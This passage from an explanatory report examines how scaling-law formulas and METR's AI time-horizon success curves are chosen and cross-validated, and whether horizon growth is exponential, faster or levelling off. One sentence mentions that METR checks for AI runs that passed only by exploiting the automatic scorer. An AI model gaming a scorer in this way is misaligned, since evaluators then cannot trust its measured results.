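| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | Repetition | Repetition | Repetition | Repetition |
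| Darcy (fluid flow) | Repetition | Repetition | Repetition | Repetition |
| TinyStories (simple text) | Repetition | Repetition | Repetition | Farseer |
| Chinchilla | Repetition and Farseer | Repetition | Farseer | Farseer |
| Muennighoff (repeated text) | Repetition | Repetition | Repetition | Repetition |
| Gadre (overtrained models) | Farseer | Farseer | Repetition | Repetition |
| Porian | Farseer | Repetition and Farseer | Repetition | M4 |
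| Farseer | Farseer | Farseer | Farseer | Farseer |

Among these five formulas, the one with the lowest error on the fitted runs also had the lowest extrapolation error in 11 of the 18 tests, and the one with the lowest five-fold cross-validation error did in 10, again counting ties as agreement. A formula picked at random would match in about 4, so both measures help in choosing a formula. Five-fold cross-validation is supposed to guard against over-fitting, but it did no better than the error on the fitted runs. When it chose wrongly, the chosen formula's extrapolation error was at most about 60% above the lowest.

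Larger mistakes occurred when Bryant and Liu's formula was among the candidates. On TinyStories, it had a slightly lower error than the repetition law on the fitted runs (7.6% against 8.5%) and in cross-validation. But on the runs with the most compute, its error was 18%, compared with 8% for the repetition law.

The opposite happened on the Chinchilla runs. In cross-validation, Bryant and Liu's formula had twice the error of the repetition law (2.8% against 1.4%), but on the runs with the most compute it had less than half the error (0.8% against 1.9%). The formula's error on one of the five folds was 9%, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of its total cross-validation error. A single fold can decide a comparison in the same way that a single surprising year did at Tarlee and Brigalow.

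Bryant and Liu resampled the training runs 200 times, refitted the formulas and called all 16 wins significant at p < 0.001. This is little evidence of how the formulas would compare on new runs, because the resamples all come from the same training runs and the larger runs used for scoring never change. The significance also depends on the number of resamples. In one comparison, their formula won only 62% of the resamples, which is significant with 200 resamples but would not be with 20.

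### The advantage of coupling

*Skaling* compares fewer formulas on more demanding tests. Videau and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla, Farseer and coupled laws to two sets of runs, once using a full grid of model sizes and amounts of data and once using only the edges of the grid, which take less compute. They tested each fit on interpolation and on extrapolation to larger models, more data, and both. The coupled law had the lowest error in all four interpolation tests and all twelve extrapolation tests.

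The scores were less reliable for ranking the formulas that did not come first. On the full grid of Videau and colleagues' own runs, the Chinchilla law interpolated better than the Farseer law (0.8% error against 1.7%) but did worse on the three largest runs (5.2% against 4.0%). The Chinchilla law's R², the share of the variation that it explains, was above 0.99 on both full grids, so a high R² did not guarantee accurate predictions for the largest runs.

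In a further test, Videau and colleagues sorted the Farseer runs into 14 groups by the ratio of tokens to parameters and held out the eight runs with the most compute in each. The average errors on these 112 runs were:

| Formula | All 112 runs | Groups with 10 to 40 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled (Skaling) | 0.60% | 0.88% |
| Farseer | 0.80% | 1.20% |
| Separate power law in each group | 0.99% | 0.77% |
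| Chinchilla | 2.34% | 3.47% |

The separate power laws are simple three-parameter curves of loss against compute, each fitted to one group. They did best in the range where laboratories often train models, but they cannot be used to choose between a larger model and more data. They are a good choice for a forecaster who will keep the ratio of data to model size fixed.

The evidence against the additive law is strong in the data of Everett and Qiu, Großmann and colleagues, and Videau and colleagues. It is weaker in the original Chinchilla measurements and in models trained on computer code, where the coupling exponent κ was between 0.77 and 0.90, close to the additive value of 1, and the coupled law predicted about as well as the Chinchilla law.

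Where coupling is strong, it affects expensive decisions. When the additive and coupled laws are fitted to the Farseer runs and extrapolated to ten times the compute, their recommended ratios of tokens to parameters differ about tenfold. The data still determine the loss floor, E, only weakly, because a change in κ can offset a change in E. Moving from the additive to the coupled law lowered the estimated floor from 0.45 to 0.03, but Videau and colleagues do not take this to mean that the true floor is near zero.

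The two research teams disagree about how well the Farseer law interpolates, even on the Farseer runs. Bryant and Liu found a typical error of about 0.3% for the Farseer law and 0.9% for the Chinchilla law. Videau and colleagues found 1.7% and 0.8%, which reverses the ranking. The most likely explanation is that the Farseer law is hard to fit, since it has nine parameters and Videau and colleagues report trying several optimisers without getting a substantially better result. A comparison by held-out error can therefore favour whichever formula is easier to fit.

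### Predicting one larger model

Some analysts settle on a formula by reasoning and use larger runs only as a check. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, compared CLIP and MaMMUT, two ways of training models on images with captions. They modelled the error rate in image classification as

error = A(C + B)^(−α) + E

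where C is compute. They required the error to stay positive, fall steadily with compute and approach a limit. B makes the curve level off at small scales, where a model is only guessing. They fitted the formula to runs below a compute threshold and measured its squared error above the threshold. Raising the threshold, so that more runs went into the fit, lowered the error on the rest and narrowed the forecasts.

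On all three training datasets, the fitted curves for CLIP and MaMMUT cross, with CLIP better at small scales and MaMMUT better at large ones. Someone who compared them at only one small scale would have chosen the wrong method for a large model.

The forecast accuracy for a larger CLIP model trained on 12.8 billion image-text pairs was 79.6%, with a 95% interval of 78.8% to 80.4%. An earlier project had trained such a model and measured 79.2%, which is within the interval. The equivalent forecast for MaMMUT was 82.0%, with an interval of 81.5% to 82.6%. Nezhurina and colleagues trained that model, and it reached 80.3%, well below the interval.

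Repetition may explain part of the miss. The dataset has only 1.4 billion pairs, so the large model was trained on each about nine times, while the fits used runs with little or no repetition. But the interval is also too narrow, because it reflects only uncertainty about the four constants and assumes that the formula is right and that conditions do not change.

Bryant and Liu describe a way to build intervals that include some error from the formula. They sort the runs by compute, fit the smallest 40%, predict the rest and record the errors. They repeat this with the cutoff raised in steps of 5% until it passes 85%. The spread of the recorded errors sets the width of the interval for a new, larger run. This is close to leave-future-out cross-validation, with scale in place of time. The method assumes that the next extrapolation will have about the same kind of error as the earlier ones.

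### Breaks beyond the largest run

That assumption fails if the scaling changes at a size nobody has reached. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, build breaks into their formula, which covers many variables at once, such as model size, data and learning rate. They report considerably more accurate extrapolations than with other formulas. With a single variable x and one break, the core of it is equivalent to

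L = a + b x^(−c₀) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

The exponent is c₀ below the break at d and c₀ + c₁ above it. A smaller f makes the change sharper.

This flexibility requires many runs. The one-break formula above has six parameters, and each further break adds three, or four if the break depends on two variables. AICc needs at least eight points even for the one-break formula. Großmann and colleagues could use AICc on seven points only because their broken law has no floor, a fixed sharpness and, in the version they chose, a fixed amplitude.

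More runs help locate a break only if some are near or beyond it. Suppose the largest run is at one-tenth of d, f is 0.25, the exponent rises from 0.15 to 0.40 at the break, and there is no floor. At the largest run, the break changes the loss by 0.0006%, so even a hundred runs up to that scale, with errors of 0.1%, would favour the true formula by less than 0.01 units of log likelihood. At 300 times that scale, the break makes the loss 57% lower than a simple power law would predict.

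AIC would then add a penalty of 6 for the break's three parameters and select the power law. Cross-validation would not help either, even with the largest runs held out, because every held-out run is also below the break, where the two formulas make the same predictions. By any score calculated from the existing runs, a formula with the break, one without it, and formulas with quite different breaks must all fit nearly equally well.

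A gradual break gives more warning. In the formula that Großmann and colleagues chose, about 9% of the change in exponent has happened by one-tenth of X_c. An analyst with precise measurements might detect that, but would have to distinguish it from a floor, which also bends the curve.

A Bayesian analyst can allow for an unseen break by including it in the prior. If the prior gives a 20% chance of a break within the next 300-fold increase in scale, and the existing runs fit equally well with or without one, the posterior chance is still 20%, and the forecast covers both possibilities.

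Dongwoo Lee and colleagues (2025) developed a fast way to make such forecasts in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. A prior-data fitted network is a neural network trained on a very large number of synthetic data sets drawn from a prior. During training, it receives some points from each synthetic curve and learns to predict others. An analyst can then give it a few real measurements and get a probability distribution for the loss at a larger scale, without fitting a formula.

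Lee and colleagues designed their prior to produce curves that resemble real scaling laws. On real scaling data, their network extrapolated better than single best fits and other Bayesian methods. The advantage was greatest when measurements were scarce, as in active learning, where the analyst uses the current forecast to choose which model to train next.

The network cannot detect a break that does not affect the measurements, so its forecast beyond the largest run depends on how often and how sharply the synthetic curves bend. Forecasts at Tarlee depended on the prior for the decay rate K_C in the same way. But a prior for scaling laws is easier to test, because researchers have completed scaling studies for many tasks. They can hide the largest runs in each study, forecast their loss, and count how often the true loss falls inside the stated interval.

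## Cross-validating the success curves behind METR's time horizon

A laboratory can measure the loss of a finished training run directly, but each point on a capability trend is an estimate from a fitted curve. Researchers therefore have to choose a formula for that curve before they can choose one for the trend. The best-known capability trend is in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where METR, a research non-profit, publishes estimates for leading AI models. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which it estimates the model succeeds half the time.

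### From test runs to a time horizon

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. The tasks fall into 79 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks.

METR measures a task's length by paying professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do it as fast as they can, then taking the geometric mean of the successful times. Each task typically has about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate.

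An AI model then attempts every task, usually six to eight times, and METR's staff check for runs that passed only by exploiting the scorer. METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the probability of success is

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit estimates two numbers for each AI model, h and the slope β. The odds of success are (h/t)^β, so doubling the length of the task divides the odds by 2^β. The odds are even when t = h, which makes h the 50% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, which gives

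80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6. Since (1/4)^(1/0.6) is 0.099, its 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be about 3 hours.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of about the same length as its 50% horizon. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs therefore add much less information than new tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent, all of a model's runs on a task would have the same outcome in about 60% of cases. The actual figure is 83%.

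### A penalty on the slope

In a research note of 20 March 2026, METR described a mistake in its earlier fits. Instead of simply maximising the log likelihood, the software had maximised

10 × (weighted log likelihood) − β²

The weights reduce the influence of large families, so a task in a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as a task on its own. The mistake was the last term, a penalty that pulls β towards zero. If β were zero, success would not depend on task length, so the penalty made every curve flatter than the data warranted.

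Flattening the success curve lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon and shortens a weak model's, because the curve still has to match the success rates where most of the data lie. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon. If its curve passes through a 70% success rate at 3 hours and then falls more slowly, it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Most tasks are longer than a weak model's horizon, so its curve has to match low success rates on those tasks. A flatter curve rises more slowly from those rates as tasks get shorter, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

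The table shows this for two invented AI models. At every slope, the strong one succeeds on 70% of 3-hour tasks and the weak one on 30% of 20-minute tasks.

| AI model | Horizon | Slope 0.60 | Slope 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 12.3 hours | 14.0 hours |
| Strong | 80% | 73 minutes | 68 minutes |
| Weak | 50% | 4.9 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| Weak | 80% | 29 seconds | 21 seconds |

METR found the same pattern in its real estimates. The penalty had raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. It had also generally lowered 80% horizons, with a larger effect on earlier models. METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

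### Predicting results on left-out task families

The mistake led METR to try eleven alternatives, to see whether other reasonable curves would give different horizons. One gave every AI model the same slope. Another multiplied all success probabilities by 0.995, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Others replaced the logistic curve with a different S-shape, minimised squared error instead of maximising likelihood, or used local averages and smoothing with no fixed formula.

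METR compared the curves using leave-one-family-out cross-validation. For each AI model and each family of tasks, it refitted the curve without that model's attempts on the family, predicted the model's success rates on those tasks, and scored the predictions by squared error and log score. Leaving out single tasks would have been too easy a test, because a very similar task would often have remained in the data.

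The curve with a shared slope predicted best on both scores. For the 20 AI models in METR's note, separate slopes require 40 parameters and a shared slope only 21. METR also tried pulling the slopes towards their average instead of towards zero. Predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, and an infinitely strong pull would give every model the same slope. An AI model's own results evidently contain too little information about its slope to justify estimating it separately.

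As METR describes the procedure, the other AI models' attempts on the left-out family stayed in the data, which could slightly favor a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian avoided this by dividing the 79 families into five groups and leaving out all AI models' attempts on one group at a time. With 26 AI models, the shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 scores. These scores overlap heavily and come from largely the same data as METR's, so the result is more a check on the procedure than independent evidence.

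Nguyen and Fithian then improved on the shared slope with a more flexible formula:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = αⱼ − β f(log₂ t)

Here αⱼ is the ability of AI model j, and f is a smooth rising function that converts human time into difficulty. If f is a straight line, this is the shared-slope logistic curve. Allowing f to bend improved the average scores on all 12 measures. METR had tried fitting a separate flexible curve to each AI model, but that did not score better than the shared slope. The data can therefore support a more complicated shape if all the AI models share it.

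The fitted f is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, meaning that longer tasks in this range are hardly any harder for AI models. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the gain in accuracy came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so it is weaker evidence about the newest models.

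### Why cross-validation works for these curves

Cross-validation has far more data here than it had for the soil models, which were tested on eight forecasts at Tarlee and six at Brigalow. Even if each task family counts as only one observation, there are 79 families, and at least 20 AI models have attempted the tasks. The left-out families also resemble the rest, because METR built them for the same purpose and scored them in the same way. Most predictions are interpolations, for task lengths well inside the measured range.

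An information criterion would be harder to use than leaving out whole families, because it requires knowing how many independent observations there are. If eight nearly identical runs were treated as independent, the log likelihood would count much the same evidence up to eight times. A useless extra slope could then easily improve AIC's fit term by more than the penalty of 2.

But cross-validation would not have exposed METR's mistake. The curves with the penalty predicted left-out families about as well as the corrected ones, even though their horizons differed by up to 20%. The score averages over all tasks and all AI models, while the horizon of a strong model depends on a small part of its curve.

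### Claude Opus 4.6 near the end of the task range

METR reported in January that only 31 of its 228 tasks take people 8 hours or longer, up from 14 in the previous set. Opus 4.6's horizon falls in the range covered by these few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that horizon. The upper end is more than twice as long as the longest task, so it depends entirely on the formula used for the success curve. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. That leaves few failures to show where its success rate falls.

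For this model, the reasonable curves in METR's comparison differ by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most give a shorter 50% horizon than the standard curve. The shared-slope curve, which predicted best, gives a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours instead of 12 and an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours instead of 1.2. The shared-slope figures are calculated from percentage changes in METR's note. METR nevertheless calculated its published horizons with a separate curve for each AI model.

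Part of the disagreement comes from very short tasks, where the logistic curve predicts near-certain success but AI models occasionally fail. A failure lowers the log likelihood by 6.9 if the curve gave a 99.9% chance of success, but by only 3.0 if it gave 95%. Fitting the curve to these failures therefore flattens all of it, which raises the 50% horizon.

METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, yet the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Since the 50% estimate fell when performance improved, it clearly depends on the rigid shape of the curve as well as on ability.

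Leave-one-family-out scores are a weak guide to which of these horizons is right, because the tasks in most families are too short for the curves' predictions for Opus 4.6 to differ much. A more relevant test would fit each curve to shorter tasks, such as those under 4 hours, and score its predictions for longer ones. This would be like leave-future-out cross-validation, with task length in place of time. But there would still be few long tasks to score, and none beyond 30 hours.

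### Removing the public tasks

The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of curve. METR has published 34 of its tasks, about 15%, and asked that nobody train AI models on them. Leaving these tasks out usually changes a model's 50% horizon by 5% to 10% in either direction, but for Opus 4.6 it cuts the estimate by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a group of five long machine-learning tasks. On one of them, the previous model, Opus 4.5, never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. The success rate rose from 25% to 86% on a second task and from 25% to 100% on a third. These tasks reward optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. The gains do not appear to come from training on the published solutions. Anthropic told METR that it had not done this, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised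 the tasks.

METR concludes that a few tasks can greatly change a time horizon. Cross-validation cannot show whether to include them, because the fits with and without them would be scored on different observations. The decision depends on what kind of work the horizon is supposed to represent. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and accounts for it in its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, then tasks, then runs.

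### Errors in the human times

Those intervals treat the length of each task as exactly known. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Averaging attempts reduces the error, and by METR's noise formula the geometric mean of four would be within a factor of about 1.6 in 80% of cases. But Cotra notes that the times for long tasks, which matter most for the newest AI models, are more often guesses.

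Errors in task length flatten the success curve in a similar way to the mistaken penalty. Some tasks recorded as taking 16 hours really take 6, so a strong AI model solves more "16-hour" tasks than it would if they all took 16 hours. Its 50% horizon comes out too long, and its 80% horizon usually too short.

Cross-validation cannot detect this bias either, because the left-out tasks have equally noisy times and a flattened curve best predicts success from a noisy time. The curve is wrong only as an estimate of how success depends on the true time.

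METR tried two corrections. One was to count every task longer than 8 hours as exactly 8, which cut recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. The other, a method called SIMEX, adds noise instead of removing it:

1. Multiply the human times by random errors of a known size, and refit the success curves. METR did this 200 times at each noise level.
2. Measure how the horizon changes as the added noise increases.
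3. Extend that relationship backwards, to the point where the noise would be zero.

The table shows the results for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, in hours. All the figures in the first column except the top one are again calculated from percentage changes.

| Curve | Unadjusted | Noise-adjusted | Noise-adjusted, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Logistic with 0.995 ceiling | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
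| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Weibull (another S-shape) | 11.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

After the adjustment, the curves agree much better, which suggests that much of their disagreement arose because noise affects them differently. The shared slope barely changes, which is another argument for it. This may be because one AI model's results near the end of the task range have little influence on the shared slope. But SIMEX is an uncertain extrapolation. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon rose by between 0% and 150%. METR could not rule out a true reduction anywhere between 0% and 60%.

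Other errors may work in the opposite direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from 29 November, found that counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The usual average includes only people who finished, so a task that several others failed can look short. Allowing for random uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

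All the AI models take the same tasks, so they share these errors. If METR's human times are 50% too long, so is every horizon. METR resamples the tasks separately for each AI model, so its intervals do not show how strongly two models' errors are correlated. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of about five hours, just below Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. An analyst could compare the two more precisely by resampling the same task families for both. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend's level but not its growth rate, and ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tested.

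### Longer tasks since November 2026

By May 2026, the 228 tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the most capable AI models reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that month, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its next update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

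*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. No task in the earlier set was that long, so the older curves could have given such a figure only by extrapolation.

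Longer tasks should make it easier to see where a strong AI model's success rate falls. But having several professionals spend a week or more on each task is expensive, and expert estimates of task length are noisier than repeated timings. For some of the open-ended tasks, people also have to judge whether the model succeeded. In one, AI models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

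The curve may also change shape on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with the logarithm of human time, as it does over most of the present range. If difficulty were nearly flat between 20 and 60 hours, as it is between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability could triple an AI model's horizon.

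## Whether METR's time horizon grows exponentially, faster, or levels off

The time horizon grows exponentially if every doubling takes the same length of time. On a graph with a logarithmic scale for the horizon, exponential growth is a straight line. The line bends upward if each doubling takes less time than the last (superexponential growth), and downward if the horizon is levelling off. METR's horizons begin with GPT-2 in 2019, so they cover fewer than eight years. A gentle bend in either direction is hard to see over that period, but it can change a forecast enormously.

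### The original straight line

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and fitted the first trend to it. They used least squares to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date for 11 leading AI models, from GPT-2 to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The line explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms. Because the horizon rose from a few seconds to about an hour, a slightly bent line would also explain nearly all of the variation, so the close fit is weaker evidence for a straight line than it sounds.

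A linear curve and a hyperbola both fitted poorly. Kwa and colleagues decided against more flexible curves, such as a double exponential or a logistic (S-shaped) curve, because they thought the extra parameters would probably over-fit the 11 data points. The double exponential includes the exponential as a special case, and the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so the data could hardly have ruled out either. They came closest to a held-out test when they fitted the trend to models from 2023 to 2025, tested only on the longer tasks, and extended it back in time. The fitted trend had a doubling time of 191 days and roughly matched the earlier models.

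If the trend continued, AI models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031, with 80% probability. This forecast depends far more on how fast horizons grow than on how long they are now. OpenAI's o1 has a 39-minute horizon, which is about eight doublings short of a month. If every horizon were half as long, the forecast date would be 0.6 years later, but if horizons took twice as long to double, it would be 4.8 years later.

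### Faster doubling since 2024

The growth rate was already uncertain in that first analysis. A fit to the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 104 days, and Kwa and colleagues could not tell whether the difference was noise. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from 2026, estimates that horizons had grown about tenfold a year since 2024, doubling every 110 days, after growing about threefold a year before that.

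Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. Revising the tasks raised the estimated growth rate by about a quarter.

On the other hand, the speed-up may be larger when measured by ability than by horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. The leading models passed 30 minutes around the end of 2024, so each of the fast doublings since then has required a larger gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth, and they stress that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons.

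A faster trend since 2024 could be part of a continuing acceleration, or a single change from one exponential to a steeper one. *METR Time Horizons* takes the second view and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the fast growth to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which companies could expand quickly only while it was a small share of their computing costs.

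### A sigmoid with its midpoint in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the data support levelling off about as well as exponential growth. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, another name for an S-shaped curve:

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

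Here h is the horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. Growth in minutes per day is fastest at the inflection point, where the curve is at half its ceiling. In the fit, that point falls on 6 June 2025. The fitted curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

Ge and colleagues do not state the ceiling in their text, but it can be estimated from the inflection point. METR's estimates at the time were 92 minutes for o3 (April 2025) and 110 minutes for Grok 4 (July 2025), so the curve must have been near 100 minutes at the inflection point in June. The ceiling is twice that, or a little over three hours.

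The two errors are not comparable, because Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to horizons in minutes, while METR fitted the exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. If a curve is 20% too high for both a model with a 3-minute horizon and one with a 150-minute horizon, the two errors are equal on a logarithmic scale, but in squared minutes the second is 2,500 times as large.

The effect is clear when we redo the calculation with METR's horizons for the 15 models. A straight line fitted to the logarithms has a mean squared error of about 330, close to the published 340. More than 95% of that error comes from the four newest models, o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. All four had longer horizons than the exponential predicted, so most of the error that counts against the exponential is a sign that growth had been faster than its long-run rate.

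Refitting the exponential to the horizons in minutes reduces its error to about 90. The sigmoid still fits better, and its AICc would be about 13 units lower. But that calculation assumes the typical error is the same number of minutes for GPT-2, with a horizon of a few seconds, as for GPT-5, with a horizon of more than two hours. The sigmoid also has to be nearly flat in the early years, so it gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute, while METR's estimate is about four minutes. A sigmoid fitted to the logarithms of the horizons would be close to a plain exponential, because the newest models lie above the straight-line fit.

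Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They say the fit is in-sample, their models have more parameters, and the different loss functions make the comparison unfair. They also think continued exponential growth is plausible, and say they want to show how fragile the forecasts are, not offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Their second model has a better theoretical motivation. It treats the horizon as a product of two technologies, the base language model and reasoning. Reasoning is extra training to work through a problem in steps, and it began with OpenAI's o1 series in 2024. Each technology follows its own sigmoid. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, after which progress would level off unless there was another breakthrough.

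Ge and colleagues prove that a product of sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points first grows exponentially, then more and more slowly as each technology matures, and finally levels off. During the slowdown the doubling time should lengthen, but it has shortened since 2024. The theory is consistent with this if a new technology arrives partway through, as reasoning did. But it is then of little use for forecasting, because the forecast depends on whether another one will arrive.

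The published errors cannot show that sigmoids describe the two technologies better than exponentials. The two-part model has an error of 204 with sigmoids and 2,875 with exponentials. But the exponential version includes METR's plain exponential, which has an error of 340, as the limiting case where reasoning contributes nothing. With the right parameter values, it could therefore have an error of 340 or less. Its error is much higher because the fitting procedure maximised the likelihood of the AI models' results on individual tasks instead of minimising this error.

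### Horizons measured after the fits

METR had evidence against the three-hour ceiling nearly seven weeks before Ge and colleagues posted their paper. On 19 December 2025, METR added Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the paper's 15 models and had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. Its interval is wide, but the lower end, 5.3 hours, is well above the ceiling.

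The two-part model did little better. According to Ge and colleagues, its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. The exponential fitted to their 15 AI models gives a time horizon of less than five hours for that month.

The table compares forecasts for late 2026. The first three are new calculations. The two with fixed doubling times start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon in February 2025 and run to 20 November 2026.

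| Forecast | Horizon in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid of Ge and colleagues | At most about 3.3 hours |
| Doubling every 212 days (all models to early 2025) | 8 hours |
| Doubling every 104 days (2024 models only) | 67 hours |
| Cotra's median, made in January 2026 | 24 hours |

Faisal gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months. The newest models have reportedly reached a time horizon of one working week. If that means 40 hours, it is 12 times the sigmoid's ceiling and five times what the original exponential would have given. Cotra's forecast put the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th at 40. By March she was calling that forecast much too conservative.

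The 40-hour figure is rough and second-hand, and it comes from the new task set that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November. But it would have to be badly wrong for either of the two low forecasts to be right. Newsroom America also reports that the update shows continued exponential growth in some capabilities, with weaker results on tasks that require judgement.

None of this rules out a higher ceiling. METR did not fit a logistic curve because small differences in the early data can lead to very different ceilings, and the algebra supports this. When a logistic curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential it started on is only 11% higher. At a quarter of the ceiling the exponential is 33% higher, and at half it is twice as high. Horizons in the data of Ge and colleagues typically differ from the straight line by a factor of about 1.5, so a forecaster could easily miss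 the slowdown until the horizon had reached a third or more of its ceiling, and a ceiling of 200 hours would barely show in today's data.

### Four curves in one Bayesian analysis

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, compares curves by fitting a single Bayesian model to the results on METR's enlarged task set, without first reducing each AI model's results to one horizon. In this model, a task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time humans take to do it, plus random variation, and an AI model's ability depends on its release date. Ability is on the same scale as the logarithm of the horizon, so a linear rise in ability means exponential growth in the horizon.

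The post tries linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating curves for ability. In leave-one-out cross-validation, their ELPD scores differ by at most about 6 points, or about 3 if the analysis includes METR's older models. The post treats the four curves as tied, but their forecasts differ greatly, as the table shows. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that uses it to mark an AI able to automate coding.

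| Curve for ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

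A 6-point lead in ELPD is less clearly a tie than the post suggests. It equals 12 units of AIC, which would normally count as strong evidence. The post gives a standard error for each curve's score, but the uncertainty of a lead depends on the paired differences between the two curves' scores.

Leave-one-out is also a weak test of a trend in this kind of statistical model. Each held-out observation is presumably one AI model's result on one task, so that AI model's results on the other tasks stay in the fit and largely determine its estimated ability, whatever the shape of the trend. Most of the score therefore measures how well the analysis describes the tasks, which it does in the same way for all four curves. A better test would hold out every result of the newest AI models and forecast them from the older ones.

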